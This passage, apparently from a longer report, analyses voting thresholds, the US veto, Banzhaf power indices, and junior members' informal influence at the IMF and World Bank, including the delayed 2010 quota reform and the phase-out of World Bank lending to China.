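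The BRICS also had ways to retaliate. With a few allies they could have refused to extend the deadline for the next quota review, or they could have stopped lending through the New Arrangements to Borrow. They did neither. Wade and Vestergaard describe them as always weighing their demand for more votes against the need to keep the IMF working. More votes in a weaker IMF would have been less useful to them. Instead, the BRICS put some of their effort into founding their own lending institutions.

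### What the delay cost

China spent five more years with 3.8 percent of the votes instead of 6.1 percent, while it produced about an eighth of world output. Members due to lose votes gained from the wait. Saudi Arabia and Belgium, for example, kept shares they had agreed to give up in 2010.

Opponents of the reform pointed out that the IMF did not run out of money. It had about $1.28 trillion available in early 2015, but only a quarter of this came from quotas. The rest was borrowed, including $418 billion through separate loan agreements with about 32 countries. The United States had contributed nothing to these agreements. Borrowed money is less dependable because lenders can decline to renew their loans. Loans also earn no votes, so emerging economies that lent money gained no more say in the IMF.

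The delay mainly hurt the United States' reputation. The country lost no votes beyond those it had agreed to give up in 2010. But its officials, who had long lectured other countries about their international responsibilities, were lectured by China, Russia, Brazil and India at the G20. When Congress finally acted, the People's Bank of China politely mentioned the "protracted delay" in *The PBC Welcomes the Ratification by the U.S. Congress* (2015). The Center for Global Development thought the delay had damaged US leadership far more than the conditions would, but expected the country's standing to recover.

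The most lasting harm to the under-represented members was probably the delay to the next round of reform. In the 2010 agreement, members had brought forward the Fifteenth General Review of Quotas to January 2014 and agreed that it should raise the shares of dynamic economies further. The Executive Board put off starting work on it, hoping to make the 2010 reform easier to finish. The promised review of the quota formula had ended without a new formula, and members had made that dispute part of the Fifteenth Review.

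The governors moved the review's deadline to January 2015 and then to 15 December 2015, the last date the Articles allowed. The IMF missed that deadline, and Congress passed the law three days later. The IMF's *Fifteenth General Review of Quotas*, a board report from January 2016, proposed the 2017 Annual Meetings as the new target, more than three and a half years after the date in the original bargain.

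## What can the United States block, and what can smaller members block?

The United States has about 16 percent of the votes in each institution. Whether it can block a decision alone depends on the threshold, the share of votes a proposal needs to pass. It can block a decision that needs 85 percent, because that takes just over 15 percent of the votes, but not one that needs a majority, because that takes about half.

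The table lists the main voting thresholds and the treaty article that sets each one. Its sources are the IMF's *Articles of Agreement* (2020), an IMF list of special majorities (2016), and the World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement*.

| Votes needed | IMF | IBRD |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | Anything without a special threshold, including ordinary loans (XII.5(c)) | Anything without a special threshold, including ordinary loans (V.3(b)) |
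| Majority of governors, with a majority of all votes | – | Suspending a member that breaks its obligations (VI.2) |
| 70% | Setting the interest rate on loans (V.8(d)); postponing a repayment (V.7(g)); suspending a member's voting rights (XXVI.2(b)) | – |
| 75% | – | Increasing the bank's capital (II.2(b)) |
| 80% | – | Adding elected directors (V.4(b)) |
| 85% | Changing any quota (III.2(c)); a general allocation of reserve assets (XVIII.4(d)); selling gold (V.12(b)); expelling a member (XXVI.2(c)); amending the Articles (XXVIII(a)) | Amending the Articles (VIII(a)) |
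| Every member's acceptance | Amending the right to withdraw, or the rule that no quota changes without its holder's consent (XXVIII(b)) | Amending the right to withdraw, the limit on shareholders' liability, or the right to keep one's share when capital grows (VIII(b)) |

The thresholds of 70 percent or more apply to all the votes in the institution, not just the votes cast, so abstaining or never answering has the same effect as voting no. Congress could hold up the 2010 reform by not acting on it.

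At the IMF, the US veto covers amendments, quota changes, gold sales and expulsions. It also covers general allocations, in which the IMF creates new reserve assets and distributes them in proportion to quotas. At the IBRD the veto is much narrower. A capital increase needs only 75 percent of the votes, even though most people would call it major and the Congressional Research Service describes 85 percent as the rule for "major policy decisions". The United States held 16.07 percent of the votes in December 2025, so it would need partners with about another 9 percent to block an increase.

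The United States cannot block an ordinary loan from either institution by its votes alone. It also cannot block IMF decisions that require a 70 percent majority, because blocking them takes more than 30 percent of the votes. The United States, Japan and Germany together have only 28 percent.

Borrowers are in an even weaker position when members decide whether to waive the conditions for using IMF money or bar a country from using it. In these decisions, a borrower loses one vote for every SDR 400,000 it has drawn, and a creditor, whose currency the IMF has lent out, gains votes at the same rate. Members get one vote per SDR 100,000 of quota, and the adjustment stops once borrowing equals the quota, so a heavy borrower can lose up to a quarter of its quota-based votes.

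Small members have one protection that does not depend on money. Three fifths of the members must accept any amendment, so any 77 of the IMF's 191 members can block one, however few votes they hold. The 45 African countries that share three directors would need 32 partners to block one.

### How the veto survived a falling share

The United States began with far more votes than it needed to block a change in IMF quotas. The founders' schedule of quotas gave it $2.75 billion out of $8.8 billion, or 31 percent. The original IMF treaty, as printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large, required 80 percent of the votes for any change in quotas, so blocking one took just over 20 percent. The threshold is now 85 percent, and the current US share would be too small to block a change if it were still 80.

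The World Bank made a similar change in February 1989, when members raised the threshold for amending the *Articles of Agreement of the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development* (1944) from the original 80 percent to 85 percent. In *22 U.S.C. § 282n*, Congress also authorised the United States to accept higher thresholds at the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank arm that invests in private companies. The threshold for amendments there could rise from 80 to 85 percent, and the threshold for capital increases from 75 to 80 percent. Forethought lists the threshold for capital increases as 85 percent today.

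The United States could not impose these changes alone, and the other members also gained from them. A group of junior members can now block a decision with just over 15 percent of the votes, instead of the 20 percent it once needed.

Departures from the IMF's quota formula have also helped preserve the US veto. Colodenco and colleagues calculate that applying the formula strictly to all quotas would cut the US voting share to 13.99 percent and raise China's to 13.84 percent. They call this a non-starter in current negotiations. The United States would lose its sole veto but could still block any 85 percent decision with one ally holding a little over 1 percent of the vote. China could do the same with an ally holding about 1.2 percent, which Washington may find harder to accept.

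The United States can also use its IMF veto to keep that veto. If every other member's votes grew by about 12 percent while the US total stayed the same, the US share would fall to 15 percent and the United States would lose its veto. But that would require a quota increase, which needs 85 percent of the votes, so the United States could block it.

The United States has no such guarantee at the IBRD, because it cannot block a capital increase by itself. To keep its share, it has to buy new stock, and Congress must provide the money. The US share rose from 15.84 to 16.07 percent between two editions of a briefing by the Congressional Research Service (2025), probably because the United States had paid for more of the stock available to it.

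### Could junior members form a veto of their own?

It takes at least three junior members to reach 15 percent of the votes at the IMF. Japan, China and Germany together hold 17.5 percent. Emerging and developing economies hold about 40 percent, so together they could block everything the United States can, as well as decisions that need a 70 percent majority. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa have about 14 percent, and adding Saudi Arabia's 2 percent would put them above 15 percent.

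The IBRD voting shares agreed in 2018, which Vestergaard and Wade list, would give Japan, China and India a combined 15.5 percent, enough to block any amendment.

The countries that could form these blocs often want opposite things. Japan and China are the two largest junior members, and one of Vestergaard and Wade's informants said that Japan "would rather sink to the bottom of the sea" than let China overtake it as a World Bank shareholder. Emerging economies also compete with each other for votes, as they did in 2010.

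The constituency system makes it harder to form a blocking group. On the Executive Board, a country that wants to block a proposal may share a director with countries that do not, and the director must cast all their votes together. Members vote separately only on matters that go to the governors.

A veto is also more useful to a country that likes things as they are. Emerging economies mostly want larger quotas, new reserve assets and a different distribution of votes, all of which need 85 percent of the vote at the IMF. If they block a quota increase to get better terms, they delay something they want. The United States has less to lose from a deadlock that leaves its share intact. In 2015 the BRICS had some leverage of this kind and chose not to use it.

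Blocs are fragile, too. A group with 16 percent of the votes can no longer block a decision once a country with 2 percent accepts a side deal, so the other side only has to win over the member that is easiest to persuade. The United States doesn't need partners to block a decision, although its government does have to deal with Congress.

### Pre-emptive rights at the World Bank

A World Bank member can resist change without partners by using its pre-emptive right to buy new stock. Whenever the IBRD increases its capital, Article II of the World Bank's *Articles of Agreement* gives each member a "reasonable opportunity" to buy the same proportion of the increase as it holds of the existing capital. This lets the member avoid dilution, the loss of voting share that occurs when others receive new stock.

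Suppose a bank has 1,000 shares and one member holds 50 of them, or 5 percent. The bank wants to issue 100 new shares to a fast-growing country that has too few. If that country gets them all, the first member's holding falls to about 4.5 percent. With a pre-emptive right, the member can claim five of the new shares and stay at exactly 5 percent. If every other member does the same, nobody's percentage changes, including the fast-growing country's. The bank can raise that country's percentage only if other members agree to buy fewer shares than they are entitled to.

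The IMF protects its members less. It cannot change a member's quota without that member's consent, but it can reduce the member's share by raising other members' quotas.

Vestergaard and Wade argue that pre-emptive rights in effect give every shareholder a veto over any cut to its own share. Combined with the 75 percent majority needed to issue new shares, these rights make it almost impossible to realign votes without near-consensus. They also contradict the bank's long-standing principle that shares should follow economic weight.

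Any member would want this right because it protects its share of the votes. Belgium, for instance, has little reason to give up votes so that China can have more. But voting shares have to add up to 100 percent, so one member's share can grow only if another's shrinks. If all members insisted on the right, the distribution of votes would never change, no matter what happened to their economies.

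"Veto" is a little too strong a word for this right, because a member has to buy shares to use it and not every member can afford to. Developing countries left some of their 2010 shares unbought, and Vestergaard and Wade say this was often because they lacked parliamentary approval. The right is therefore worth most to rich members, who can nearly always pay.

Members can also agree not to use it, as many did in the 2018 reform. In return, the reform limited each country's loss to 5 percent of its previous share. This limit protected 24 countries, including Saudi Arabia and Belgium.

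The right applies only when the bank increases its capital, so members can also get around it by raising basic votes without issuing any shares. That takes an amendment with 85 percent of the votes, which no junior member can block alone. This would not help China, though, because its share of the votes would fall.

Vestergaard and Wade would like to replace pre-emptive rights with a limit on how far any member's shareholding can depart from its share under the World Bank's formula. But Article VIII of the *IBRD Articles of Agreement* requires all members to accept any change to these rights, so any one of the 189 members could block the replacement.

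### Measuring power with the Banzhaf index

A member's voting share can be a poor guide to its power. Someone with 49 percent of the votes in a company has no formal power if another shareholder has the other 51. A voting power index is meant to account for this by measuring how often a member's vote would change the outcome.

The Banzhaf index is one of the most common. To calculate it, list every possible coalition of members that might vote for a proposal, and mark those with enough votes to win. A member has a "swing" in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. Then:

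Banzhaf index of a member = that member's swings ÷ all members' swings added together

This is the normalised version, in which the members' scores add up to 1. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the IMF's Board of Governors, also defines an absolute version, which divides a member's swings by the number of coalitions the other members could form. The result is the probability that the member's vote decides the outcome if every coalition is equally likely.

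A joint AI project in which one state held a majority might have four members, with 52, 16, 16 and 16 percent of the votes. These members can form 16 coalitions, counting the one with no members.

| Votes needed | Winning coalitions | Swings of the large member | Swings of each small member | Index of the large member | Index of each small member | Small members needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
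| More than 50% | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | they cannot |
| Two thirds | 7 | 7 | 1 | 7/10 | 1/10 | 3 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2 |
| 85% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

Under simple majority voting, the large member's vote alone decides whether a proposal passes. The small members hold 48 percent of the votes between them but cannot change any outcome.

At a two-thirds threshold, the large member needs one partner, because 52 and 16 make 68. It has a swing in all seven winning coalitions. Each of the three small members has a swing only in the one coalition where it is the sole partner. The large member therefore has seven of the ten swings.

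If decisions need 85 percent of the votes, the large member and two partners fall just short with 84 percent. A proposal passes only if all four members support it, so each has one swing and a quarter of the power, whether it holds 16 percent of the votes or 52.

That equality makes decisions much harder to pass. When the required majority rises from two thirds to 85 percent, a small member's index rises from 1/10 to 1/4, but it still has one swing and a 1 in 8 probability of deciding the outcome. Its share of power grows only because the large member loses six of its seven swings. The number of winning coalitions falls from seven to one, and nothing passes without unanimity.

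### What the calculations show for the IMF

The IMF's 191 members can form about 3 × 10⁵⁷ coalitions, too many to list. Dennis Leech, an economist at the University of Warwick, developed algorithms for games of this size and used them in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* to calculate each member's Banzhaf power in 1999. Leech and Leech (2003) applied the method to both the IMF and the World Bank and found that weighted voting gives the United States more power than its votes suggest, at the expense of all other members. At the time, the United States had 17.1 percent of the votes at the IMF but at least 20.4 percent of the power, and 16.4 percent of the votes at the World Bank but at least 19.5 percent of the power.

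This happens because small members that vote independently tend to split about evenly, so the largest member often settles the result. In the theoretical case of one large member and an ever-growing number of tiny ones, the large member's Banzhaf index approaches 1.

High thresholds have the opposite effect, as in the four-member example. Leech therefore advised the United States to support simple majorities for all decisions if it wanted more influence in a democratic IMF. That follows from the index, but the index gives equal value to passing a proposal and blocking one. A government fairly satisfied with the existing rules may sensibly prefer a guaranteed veto to a better chance of winning votes. The United States insisted on protecting its veto in the 2010 package, which suggests that it has this preference.

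Constituencies distort power further. In *A New Analysis of A Priori Voting Power in the IMF*, Leech and Leech treated the Executive Board as a two-stage system in which members vote within their constituency and the director then casts all the group's votes. They found that this gave some smaller European countries, particularly Belgium and the Netherlands, far more power than their size would suggest, because a country that leads a constituency can in effect use the other members' votes as well as its own. India holds a majority of the votes in its constituency, so its partners Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Bhutan can never change how the group votes.

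Kurz (2016), in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, calculated exact power indices for all 188 members before and after the 2010 reform took effect. Kurz found that Banzhaf shares are "rather sensitive" to changes in the voting threshold, so any estimate of how much power the reform shifted depends on the majority a decision requires.

The reform left the US veto over decisions that need 85 percent of the votes unchanged, but made it easier for China to block them. China used to need partners with over 11 percent of the votes and now needs partners with about 9 percent. The combined share of China, India and Brazil rose from 7.9 to 10.9 percent, still well short of a veto. Leech and Leech were unimpressed by the reforms they studied, and subtitled their paper "Recent Quota Reforms Give Little Cause for Celebration".

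### Are all coalitions equally likely?

The usual objection to these figures is that the Banzhaf index treats every coalition as equally likely, when in fact governments have allies they tend to vote with. According to Vestergaard and Wade, Japan agrees to almost anything the United States wants in these institutions, so a coalition that includes both is much more likely than one that includes only one of them.

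Alliances can change the results. In the four-member example with a two-thirds threshold, suppose one small member always votes with the large one. Together they have 68 percent of the votes and can pass any proposal, so the other two small members have no power, although the index gives them a tenth each. If all three small members always vote together instead, the large member cannot pass anything without them, and their combined share of the power rises from three tenths to half.

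Defenders of the index reply that it measures *a priori* power, meaning the power that the rules create before anyone knows who will side with whom. Treaties last for decades, and a state deciding whether to join an organisation cannot assume that today's alignments will last as long. Researchers can also include members' preferences in the calculation. *Implications of the Quota & Voice Reform of the IMF* (Pogorelskiy, 2010) used both ordinary and preference-based indices to study the 2008 reform, and found that the changes in some members' power were broadly in line with the reform's stated goals.

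This is a good defence of using the index to compare possible voting rules, but a much weaker one of using it to predict decisions at the IMF, where the main alliances are well known and directors usually decide by consensus. A junior member choosing between a two-thirds and an 85 percent threshold should probably calculate its power both with every coalition equally likely and with the dominant member's closest ally always on its side. In the four-member example, the two small members outside that alliance have no power at two thirds but a veto each at 85 percent.

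## How much influence do junior members have in practice?

The two Executive Boards rarely hold the votes that voting power calculations assume. Directors normally talk until nobody objects strongly enough to insist on a vote. A junior member's influence therefore depends mostly on that discussion and on what happens before it.

### How a loan reaches the board

Luongo (2025), in *Small State Influence at the IMF Executive Board*, describes the usual path of an IMF loan. A government asks the IMF for a loan. Staff draft a programme and negotiate the terms with the country's officials, sometimes over several visits. They then write a report recommending the loan, and the directors consider the finished package. The directors approve almost every loan that gets this far, so any real dispute has usually happened earlier. IMF employees told Luongo that staff often consult directors in advance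 to deal with their concerns.

According to *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone 2008), directors must also accept or reject a loan proposal without amending it, because staff have already negotiated it with the borrower. This gives a good deal of power to whoever shapes the proposal. Formally, that is the managing director, who heads the staff and chairs the Executive Board.

*Reassessing World Bank conditionality* (Winter et al., 2025) points out that most World Bank loans pass without any board discussion because no director asks for one. A lone vote against a loan at the board achieves little, even when the dominant member casts it. By 1981 the United States had voted against 112 World Bank loans because of the borrowers' human rights records, and the board turned down none of them.

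### Who leads the two institutions

The head of each institution controls what the directors see, so it matters who chooses the head. An American has always led the World Bank and a European the IMF. No treaty requires this, and a simple majority of votes on the Executive Board is enough to appoint someone else.

The Congressional Research Service's *Selecting the World Bank President* (2023) traces the custom to the end of the Second World War, when the United States was the only country with capital to spare and the bank expected to raise its money on American markets. Fred Vinson, the US Treasury secretary, thought an American should therefore lead the bank, and that it would be "impracticable" for Americans to lead both the bank and the IMF. The bank stopped depending on American markets long ago, but the custom has survived. An American has also traditionally held the IMF's second-highest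 post, and the US government typically picks the person.

The United States could not impose any of this alone with 16 percent of the votes. The custom lasts because Americans and Europeans support each other's candidates, and high-income countries together hold a majority. Emerging economies could win a vote only if some high-income countries sided with them.

Junior members challenged the American nominee for World Bank president in 2012, the first time the post had more than one candidate. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala and José Antonio Ocampo, former finance ministers of Nigeria and Colombia, stood against Jim Yong Kim. Each had some members' support, but Kim won. In 2023 nobody stood against the American nominee, Ajay Banga, perhaps because other governments saw little point in nominating someone who would lose.

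Regional development banks have held more open contests. Akinwumi Adesina of Nigeria beat seven rivals for the presidency of the African Development Bank in 2015, with 58 percent of shareholders' votes. Five candidates competed to lead the Inter-American Development Bank in 2022, and Ilan Goldfajn of Brazil won.

### Does consensus help small members?

A director with 2 percent of the votes has little effect on a formal vote but can still hold up a consensus. This is the main reason to think that consensus gives small members more influence than their voting share would. Luongo adds that open splits hurt the IMF's legitimacy by making it look like a tool of its largest members. Governments then become less willing to follow its advice and more interested in founding alternatives. Directors from small countries know who supported which loan and why, so they can embarrass the large members.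 In Luongo's account, the large members secure these directors' cooperation by giving them more say over their own countries' loans, which they usually care about most.

A recent IMF loan to Argentina shows both the threat and its limits. About half of the directors reportedly worried that the loan had more to do with the Trump administration's liking for President Javier Milei than with Argentina's policies. Their concerns reached the press, but the loan still went through.

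An objection from a large shareholder also carries more weight than one from a small shareholder, even when the board decides by consensus. *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics* (Copelovitch and Powers, 2021) quotes a description of the board's practice as consensus "with respect given to the relative voting power of the states".

Stone's account, which he calls informal governance, is more pessimistic. He argues that the IMF runs on two sets of rules. In ordinary times, staff design loans with little interference and the formal procedures work more or less as written. But the United States, sometimes called the "G1" inside the IMF, can take temporary control when it has an urgent strategic interest in a borrower.

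To explain how a member with 17 percent of the votes can do this, Stone compares the United States to a minority shareholder who controls a company by putting in more effort than everyone else. The United States has more diplomats and better information than other members, and the IMF's headquarters are in its capital, so it can influence a proposal while staff are still writing it. By the time other directors see the proposal, they can no longer amend it, and on his view the habit of deciding by consensus then helps the United States by discouraging them from voting against it.

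Stone gives two reasons why other members tolerate this. They broadly agree with the United States about what the IMF is for, so US interventions seldom hurt them. Letting the United States have its way occasionally also gives it a reason to keep using the IMF instead of acting alone. The arrangement breaks down if the United States intervenes too often, and Stone saw growing evidence that it had done so.

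A few junior members have had smaller privileges of the same kind. Stone found that France and Britain intervened on behalf of some of their former colonies in Africa. Elsewhere the United States reserved this privilege for itself, and it rebuffed Japan's attempts to influence the IMF's programmes in Indonesia and South Korea.

Luongo and Stone both describe a bargain in which the United States prevails on the cases it cares about, but they differ over what small members get in return. Stone's account implies that the borrowers that matter to Washington should get the easiest terms, while Luongo's implies that a country should also gain from holding a seat on the board, whether or not it has a powerful ally.

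### Do friends of the United States get easier loans?

Researchers can rarely observe private pressure, so they look for its effects. They usually use UN General Assembly votes to measure how close each borrower is to the United States, then check whether closer countries get more money or fewer conditions. Thacker (1999) was among the first to study IMF lending this way. Steinwand and Stone (2007), in *The International Monetary Fund*, reviewed the research and reported substantial evidence that major shareholders influence every stage of lending, from who borrows to how strictly the IMF enforces its conditions.

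Dreher and Jensen (2007) found that countries voting with the United States at the UN received fewer conditions on IMF loans, especially before elections. This fits political favouritism, since unpopular reforms hurt a government most just before an election. But governments that vote with the United States may also have economic policies the IMF already favours, so its staff would ask for fewer changes.

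Stone tested his theory on IMF programmes from 1992 to 2002, measuring how many policy areas their conditions covered. US influence reduced that number, but only for important countries in enough trouble to ask for US help. For most borrowers, staff adjusted the conditions to local circumstances with little sign of US interference. The period included the post-communist transition and the East Asian financial crisis, when the United States had unusually strong reasons to intervene, so the results may overstate how often it does.

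The best evidence on the World Bank comes from Clark and Dolan (2020), in *Pleasing the Principal*. They studied the bank's policy loans, which support a government's general budget in return for reforms, from 2005 to October 2018. They mostly compared each country with itself, checking whether it got more conditions in years when it voted less often with the United States. Moving from the voting position closest to the United States to the most distant was associated with about 30 percent more conditions, covering about 60 percent more policy areas. On a loan with eight conditions, that is two or three extra. Clark and Dolan call the effects "not overwhelmingly large".

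These findings are also a little fragile. The link with the number of conditions was no longer statistically significant when Clark and Dolan left out every loan with missing data, which removed over 40 percent of the sample, or when they controlled for each year separately. The link with the number of policy areas held in both tests. US aid, another common sign of a close relationship, had no clear connection with conditions.

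Clark and Dolan's explanation is that World Bank staff anticipate what the United States wants. Some may do so deliberately, since the bank depends on US money, and others may share the US outlook. Americans made up a quarter of the staff between 2006 and 2015, while the next largest nationality, Indians, made up 6 percent. Officials whom Clark and Dolan interviewed doubted that staff would deliberately remove conditions for a country friendly with the United States, but found it plausible that they would rush its loan and drop some conditions in the process.

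One of those officials, who had represented the United States on both boards, remembered ambassadors getting in touch about pending IMF agreements but could not remember any country asking for easier World Bank conditions. This suggests that Stone's account of active intervention fits the IMF better than the World Bank, where less is usually at stake for the borrower.

Counting conditions is a crude way to measure how demanding a loan is. Winter and colleagues cite a 2017 loan to Serbia whose single condition required the government to announce at least 20 public bids for state-controlled companies. A 2014 loan to Argentina had over 60 conditions, but many were as vague as "increasing policy coordination".

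Winter and colleagues therefore analysed the wording of 3,641 World Bank loan agreements from 1995 to 2021. They chose words typical of strict or lenient conditions, scored other words by how similar their contexts were to those of the chosen words, and used the scores to rate each loan. Countries that voted with the United States, or with the five powerful members as a group (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain), did not get more lenient wording. Larger loans had stricter conditions, and loans approved in the last quarter of the bank's financial year had looser ones, probably because staff were hurrying to use up their budgets.

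When the researchers counted conditions instead, the usual advantage for countries friendly with the United States reappeared. Those countries seem to get fewer conditions, but not easier ones. A score based on words only roughly measures how hard a reform is for a government, and an average over thousands of loans could easily hide a few important interventions. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that US politics shapes the bank's everyday lending very deeply.

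Concern about favouritism at the IMF persists. Boston University's *Toward More Effective IMF Programs* calls on the IMF to use its 2026 review of conditionality to show that political considerations will not affect how it treats borrowers.

### US influence or shared interests?

Most of these studies cannot easily separate the influence of the United States from that of its allies. Copelovitch (2010) found that from 1983 to 2003 the five largest shareholders' voting affinities with borrowers were highly correlated, at 0.75 to 0.94. A borrower favoured for being close to the United States is therefore usually close to Japan or Germany too.

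Copelovitch and Powers also question whether UN votes are a good measure of a government's closeness to the United States. General Assembly votes do not bind anyone, and some governments vote with the United States because it could cut their aid. From 1981 to 2017, a borrower's distance from the United States in UN voting had almost no simple correlation with the size of its IMF loan (−0.07) or the loan's conditions (−0.03).

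They then tried measures based on which treaties countries had signed and which international organisations they had joined, because signing and joining involve more commitment than voting. Their data covered about 150 countries from 1974 onwards. The results depended heavily on which measure they used.

| How the study measured closeness to the United States | Were closer countries more likely to get an IMF loan? | Did closer countries get fewer conditions? |
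|---|---|---|
| UN votes | Some sign of it | Yes |
| Treaties signed | No, less likely | Yes |
| Membership of international organisations | No clear link | No clear link |
| Membership of organisations with enforcement powers | No clear link | Yes |

The evidence that countries close to the United States get fewer conditions holds up fairly well, unlike the evidence that they get more loans. But closeness to the five largest shareholders as a group often predicted conditions about as well as closeness to the United States alone. When closeness was measured by membership of organisations with enforcement powers, the estimated effects were almost identical, at 25.6 for the group and 25.8 for the United States.

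The junior members in that group, Japan and the large European countries, may therefore be getting much of what they want from the IMF without having to overrule anyone. World Bank lending also hints at junior members' influence. Malik and Stone (2018), in *Corporate Influence in World Bank Lending*, found that the bank was more likely to pay out money that a project's performance did not justify when large multinationals were involved as contractors or investors. The effect was limited to companies based in the United States or Japan.

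However, a government that always wants what the United States wants will look powerful whether or not it has any influence, so cases in which the large shareholders disagree are more informative. In 1989 Mexico asked the IMF to increase a loan by 40 percent to pay its commercial creditors. The United States strongly supported the request, but Britain and Germany opposed it, and the IMF postponed the increase. On that occasion, at least, two junior members together could delay something the United States wanted.

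Forster, Honig and Kentikelenis (2025), in *Formal governance matters*, studied directors more systematically, using their comments from 3,111 IMF board discussions of developing countries between 1995 and 2015. Comments by directors from the five powerful members reflected their own countries' trade and aid interests, and these directors often referred to each other. When they called for a country to open its markets, that country's later loans contained more market-opening conditions. The directors may have been repeating what staff already planned, so the pattern does not prove that their comments changed anything. But it suggests that the discussions are more than a formality, and that a small group of countries, rather than one member, shapes them.

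### What is a seat on the board worth?

Smaller members may benefit from having their own national on the Executive Board. Kaja and Werker (2010), in *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, found that developing countries on the board could expect more than twice as much IBRD funding as those off it, an average "bonus" of $60 million. The bonus was larger when demand for loans was high, particularly for countries in the most influential seats. Kaja and Werker thought that informal norms among directors explained the bonus better than votes did.

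The main difficulty with this kind of result is that countries do not get seats at random. A government that is good at dealing with the bank may be good at getting both seats and loans, and one that expects to need money may try harder for a seat. Either would make a seat look more valuable than it is. The extra lending also goes to the countries that hold seats, so other junior members gain nothing from it and may even lose if they are competing for the same money.

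Kaja and Werker found no significant bonus at the International Development Association, which serves the poorest countries. Before 1989, countries on the association's board received more money than others. *Membership no longer has its privileges* (Morrison, 2013) suggests that this advantage then disappeared because the bank relied more on staff ratings of each country's policies to allocate money. Morrison also found no sign that board members received better ratings.

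The ratings may not be the only cause, because the Cold War ended at about the same time and may have changed how donors treated poor countries. But the explanation makes sense, since a rule for dividing money leaves directors less to bargain over. Such a rule helps the many junior members who have no seat at any given time, at the expense of the few who do.

Luongo reduced the selection problem by comparing members of two groups of African countries at the IMF. These groups have long rotated their seats in an order fixed well in advance, so a country's turn should have little to do with its need for a loan. The comparison used 10,966 conditions from 337 loan programmes between 1980 and 2019. Countries with a director or alternate director on the board had about four more conditions a year than the others.

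Luongo argues that governments sometimes want more conditions, because they can blame the IMF for reforms they would have liked to make anyway. Studies of US influence, by contrast, treat fewer conditions as the favour. The extra conditions were concentrated in two areas that could protect a government from protest. Some weakened workers' ability to organise, while others made the programme more popular by supporting "green, resilient, and inclusive growth". Conditions for spending cuts and market liberalisation, which the United States tends to favour, did not increase significantly.

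The argument is clever, but it would be more convincing if the theory had predicted more conditions from the start. Luongo acknowledges that it could have predicted either more or fewer. The total number of conditions is also consistent with large members using their power to press board members harder, so the argument depends on the types of condition. If Luongo is right, the benefit goes to governments, and workers who find it harder to organise may not see it as a gain in their country's influence.

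How directors spend their time is easier to interpret. African directors speak nearly twice as long when the board discusses their own country as when it discusses other African members. Directors also took part in 10 of the 19 loan negotiations with African countries that had a national on the board, compared with 34 of the 196 negotiations with African countries that did not. Edwin Mtei, a Tanzanian who represented the English-speaking African group, wrote in his memoir that he could give the job his full attention only after the IMF had agreed a loan for Tanzania.

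The other countries in such a group may get less from their shared director, and they wait a long time for their own turn. If the 45 African countries rotated equally through their three current seats, with each director serving two years, each country would hold a seat once every 30 years.

Even a country on the board may gain only in some areas. Clark and Dolan found that a seat on the World Bank's board made no clear difference to the number of conditions on a country's loans.

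### Leverage from the UN Security Council

Some junior members have gained more from a seat in a different organisation, the UN Security Council. Its ten temporary members serve for two years, and the United States often wants their votes. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland found in 2009 that temporary members received more World Bank projects, and in 2015 that their IMF loans had 30 percent fewer conditions.

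These studies have an advantage over those based on UN voting. A country joins and leaves the Security Council on fixed dates, so researchers can compare its loans before, during and after its term. The comparison is imperfect because countries campaign for these seats, and more capable governments may win them more often.

Later research supports only part of the finding. Copelovitch and Powers also found that temporary members had about ten fewer IMF conditions on a weighted count, but these members were no more likely to get a loan and their loans were no larger. Clark and Dolan found no reduction in World Bank conditions, though they could have missed a small effect because temporary members made up only about 10 percent of their observations.

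Copelovitch and Powers also doubt that the United States can easily trade loans for votes. A country has to ask for an IMF loan before anyone can offer it better terms, and the process can take six months or more. Other large shareholders also have to agree. Countries that already side with the United States would probably vote with it anyway, so it should not need to offer them loans in exchange.

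These are good reasons to doubt that such deals are common, but they do not explain the lighter conditions. If bargaining does produce them, a country's leverage comes from having something the United States wants outside the IMF, not from its tiny share of IMF votes, and it loses that leverage when its term ends.

### The end of World Bank lending to China

China is a much larger junior member, with the third-highest voting share at the World Bank and its own director. At the end of June 2026, news outlets reported that the bank would phase out its lending to China by 2031. Lending had already fallen from a peak of $2.42 billion in 2017 to $750 million in 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *World Bank to phase out lending to China by 2031* (2026). Ma (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that the bank would cap its remaining loans to the Chinese state at $2 billion for 2026 to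 2031.

US pressure may explain the decline in World Bank lending to China. The US has pressed development banks for years to lend less to China, and President Trump demanded in his first term that the World Bank stop completely. The decline began after 2017, his first year in office. French Hill, who chairs the House committee that oversees US policy on these banks, praised the World Bank for "long-overdue steps" and hoped that the Asian Development Bank would follow.

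The other reading is that China has become too rich to need the loans. A World Bank official said the change reflected China's progress, and China's finance ministry called it "the natural result of changing domestic needs". China is now the world's largest official creditor. It is also odd for a country to borrow from one part of the World Bank while donating to another, and China pledged $1.5 billion to the latest funding round of the Bank's International Development Association, making it the fifth-largest donor.

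Neither the bank nor China had much reason to admit to US pressure, so their statements do not settle whether it played a part. Trump had not specifically repeated his demand in his second term, but his administration was openly hostile towards China in general. Both explanations are probably partly right. China's wealth made the loans hard to defend, and US pressure may well have led the bank to end them sooner. A good test would be whether the bank also stops lending to equally rich countries that are on better terms with the US.

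The United States could not have ended the lending with its votes alone, but it did not need to win a vote if staff stopped proposing new loans and other members did not object. Many of those members borrow from the same bank, so they had little reason to defend China. China also had little reason to fight, because a limit of $2 billion over about five years is trivial for an economy of its size, and a public campaign to keep borrowing would have been awkward for a country that lends to poorer ones.

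## Have later reviews given junior members more?

Both institutions presented the 2010 reforms as a first step and promised regular reviews. Since the IMF reform took effect in January 2016, members have concluded five further rounds. Only one, the World Bank's 2018 capital increase, changed members' relative shares.

| Round | Outcome | Did relative shares change? |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank capital package, 2018 | New shares, some of them reserved for selected members | Yes |
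| IMF Fifteenth Review, ended 2020 | No quota increase | No |
| World Bank 2020 review, ended 2021 | No new shares | No |
| IMF Sixteenth Review, agreed December 2023 | 50 percent more quota for every member, blocked without US consent | No |
| World Bank 2025 review, final report April 2026 | No new shares, some training and staffing measures | No |
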